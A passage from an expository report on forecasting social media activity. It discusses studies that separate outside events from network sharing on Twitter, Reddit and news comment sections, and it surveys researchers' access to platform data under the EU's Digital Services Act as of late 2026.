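The shortest window adapts fastest but has the most random error, and it may not contain a single major event. One compromise is to refit the constant and the history coefficients on recent weeks while estimating the event effect from a much longer period. A sudden break with a known date calls instead for discarding the data from before it once enough new data have arrived. Forecasters can choose the window length by testing several on earlier data.

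### How much outside events can explain

Some misses can't be fixed, because much of the activity on a platform depends on how its users react to one another. To estimate how much, Myers and colleagues collected all of Twitter's posts for January 2011, about 3 billion, and followed 18,186 links that at least 50 users had tweeted. They also obtained the follow lists of the 1.09 million users who had posted any of the links.

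Counting the users who posted a link after someone they followed had posted it would overstate the role of the network. In a simulation where users posted at random, with no sharing, about 30 per cent of the posts looked like sharing by the time 10 per cent of users had posted, because those users happened to follow someone who had already posted.

Their model therefore gives each user two sources of exposure. Each account that posts the link exposes its followers once, after a random delay. An unseen outside source exposes everyone with a probability that changes over time. The model estimates this outside activity and the fatigue curve together from the times at which users posted.

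On average across all the links, 71 per cent of exposures came from inside the network and 29 per cent from outside. Among links to news sites, the outside share varied by subject.

| Subject | Number of links | Exposures from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 25 | 47% |
| Sports | 24 | 44% |
| World news | 824 | 26% |
| Business | 298 | 22% |
| Health | 81 | 19% |
| Technology | 226 | 18% |
| Entertainment | 117 | 18% |

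The figures for politics and sports are based on few links and have margins of 6 to 7 points. The researchers also combined links about the shooting of the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords that month. The estimated outside activity rose within ten hours of each of four developments in the story, although the model was given no information about these developments.

The 29 per cent figure describes the channel through which a link reached people, so it is not an upper limit on what event data can contribute to a forecast. A link to a news article cannot spread until a newspaper publishes the article, so much of the 71 per cent also began with an outside event. The model also assumes that the outside source reaches everyone equally, which adds uncertainty. If football fans who follow one another all see a goal on television, their posts may look like sharing. Conversely, later versions of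 Twitter recommended posts from accounts that users did not follow, and this model would count those as outside exposures. *Demarcating Endogenous and Exogenous Opinion Dynamics* (2021) explains that the data do not show which posts had outside causes, so any split is an inference.

In *Cannot Predict Comment Volume of a News Article*, He, Shen and colleagues (2020) collected 19,433 articles and more than 9 million comments from six outlets, including the Washington Post, the Daily Mail and Fox News, between October 2015 and February 2017. They tried to predict how many comments each article would receive in its first week, with and without information about its first ten comments. On average, the tenth comment arrived 25 minutes after the first.

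The table gives results for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. R² is the share of the variation that the model explains. The last column converts the average error on the log scale into a ratio between the forecast and the actual value.

| Inputs | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the article | 0.078 | 2.7 times too high or low |
| Speed of the first ten comments | 0.470 | 2.1 times |
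| All features of the first ten comments | 0.520 | 2.0 times |
| Everything | 0.560 | 1.9 times |

He and colleagues concluded that predicting comment volume from the merits of the article alone is futile. But when they removed only the comment features and kept the rest, including the article's topic in Google News, R² was still 0.185 overall and 0.327 for the Wall Street Journal. Waiting for the fiftieth comment instead of the tenth improved accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

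The same early comment rate was also followed by different final totals at different outlets. An article from Fox News and one from the Guardian both drew 0.769 comments a minute at first, but the Fox News article ended with 2,768 comments and the Guardian article with 705. A model fitted to one outlet would therefore need refitting for another.

Later work supports a middle position. ChatterNet made useful forecasts before any comments arrived. Its advantage over He and colleagues' article features is information about what else people are reading and discussing.

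The gain from outside attention was much smaller in Somvanshi and colleagues' test. They used 788,873 posts from ten Reddit communities and counted a post as viral if it ranked in the top tenth of its community and scored at least 100. For the outside signal, they used Wikipedia articles whose daily views had at least doubled during the previous seven days. They measured performance with AUC-PR, which is roughly precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.10.

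| Inputs | AUC-PR |
|---|---|
| The post and its community | 0.343 |
| With Wikipedia attention | 0.348 |
| With the year | 0.355 |
| With both | 0.358 |

Once the model included the year, Wikipedia attention added only 0.003, and the confidence intervals with and without it overlapped. But the test was about which posts succeed within a community, not how many posts people write. A major event could double the number of posts about a subject without changing which of them reach the top tenth.

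Totals are easier to forecast than single articles or users, because individual differences partly cancel. Iamnitchi and colleagues report that they can predict hourly activity on a topic with high accuracy one or two weeks ahead, but not what a particular user will do at a particular time. "High accuracy" overstates the results for the Venezuelan Twitter topics, where the TAP models made large errors on weekly totals.

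### What researchers can still collect

Forecasters need access to the posts to find out why a forecast missed, and that access has become harder to get since the main experiments. The SocialSim teams received anonymised data that came from the platforms' public APIs (interfaces through which programs request data). *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes how Twitter, now X, ended free API access for academic researchers in 2023 and how Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

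The European Union's Digital Services Act is now the main legal way for researchers to regain access to platform data. Article 40 requires very large platforms, which at least 10 per cent of the EU population use each month, to provide it. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists X and Google, which owns YouTube, among the companies covered, and records that the European Commission added Reddit in August 2026. Newly listed platforms have four months to comply, so Reddit's duties begin around December 2026.

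The act covers both public posts and platforms' internal data. Under rules the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, approved researchers can request internal data, but only to study systemic risks in the EU or measures against them. These risks include threats to elections, public security and public health. A project on forecasting disinformation before a European election could plausibly qualify, while one on Venezuelan aid would need a clear link to Europe.

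| Platform | What researchers can obtain in late 2026 | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| X | Paid API access; free public data promised to eligible researchers | X has until January 2027 to carry out its plan |
| Reddit | Public API; independent archives; access under the EU act from about December 2026 | The API restricts old data and the number of posts per request |
| YouTube | Free API; access under the EU act | A daily quota, which approved academics can ask to raise |
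| Bluesky | Public posts and follow lists through an open protocol | Few users before 2023, so little history |

X made its promise after the Commission decided that it had broken the act and fined it in December 2025. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the company will screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and drop the contract terms that prohibit them from scraping it. An outside auditor will then assess the changes. The board of national regulators judged the plan as a whole insufficient, but the Commission accepted it in July 2026 after clarifying several points.

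Even successful applicants may receive less than they expect. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the act nor the later rules define "data", and that platforms interpret it narrowly as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Daily totals by topic would be enough to fit most of the models in a forecasting comparison, but a forecaster could not use them to recheck the topic labels, separate reshares from original posts or look for coordinated accounts.

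The older experiments mostly cannot be repeated exactly. The SocialSim datasets are restricted, and collecting the same tweets again would miss any that users or the platform have since deleted, including posts by suspended accounts that may have driven some of the spikes. Repeating Myers and colleagues' study would require a complete month of posts and the follow lists of a million users, which only X could supply.

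Researchers can still test the same claims on new data. Somvanshi and colleagues combined Reddit posts from Arctic Shift, a public archive, with Wikipedia's public page views, and GDELT's event files are also free. Researchers could count every archived post on a topic and compare forecasts with and without events over the same three years, or about 156 weeks, while the TAP experiment covered three weeks per dataset. They would have to collect the posts themselves, because Somvanshi and colleagues sampled at most 1,000 posts a week from each community, and a capped sample hides the spikes that a forecaster wants to predict.
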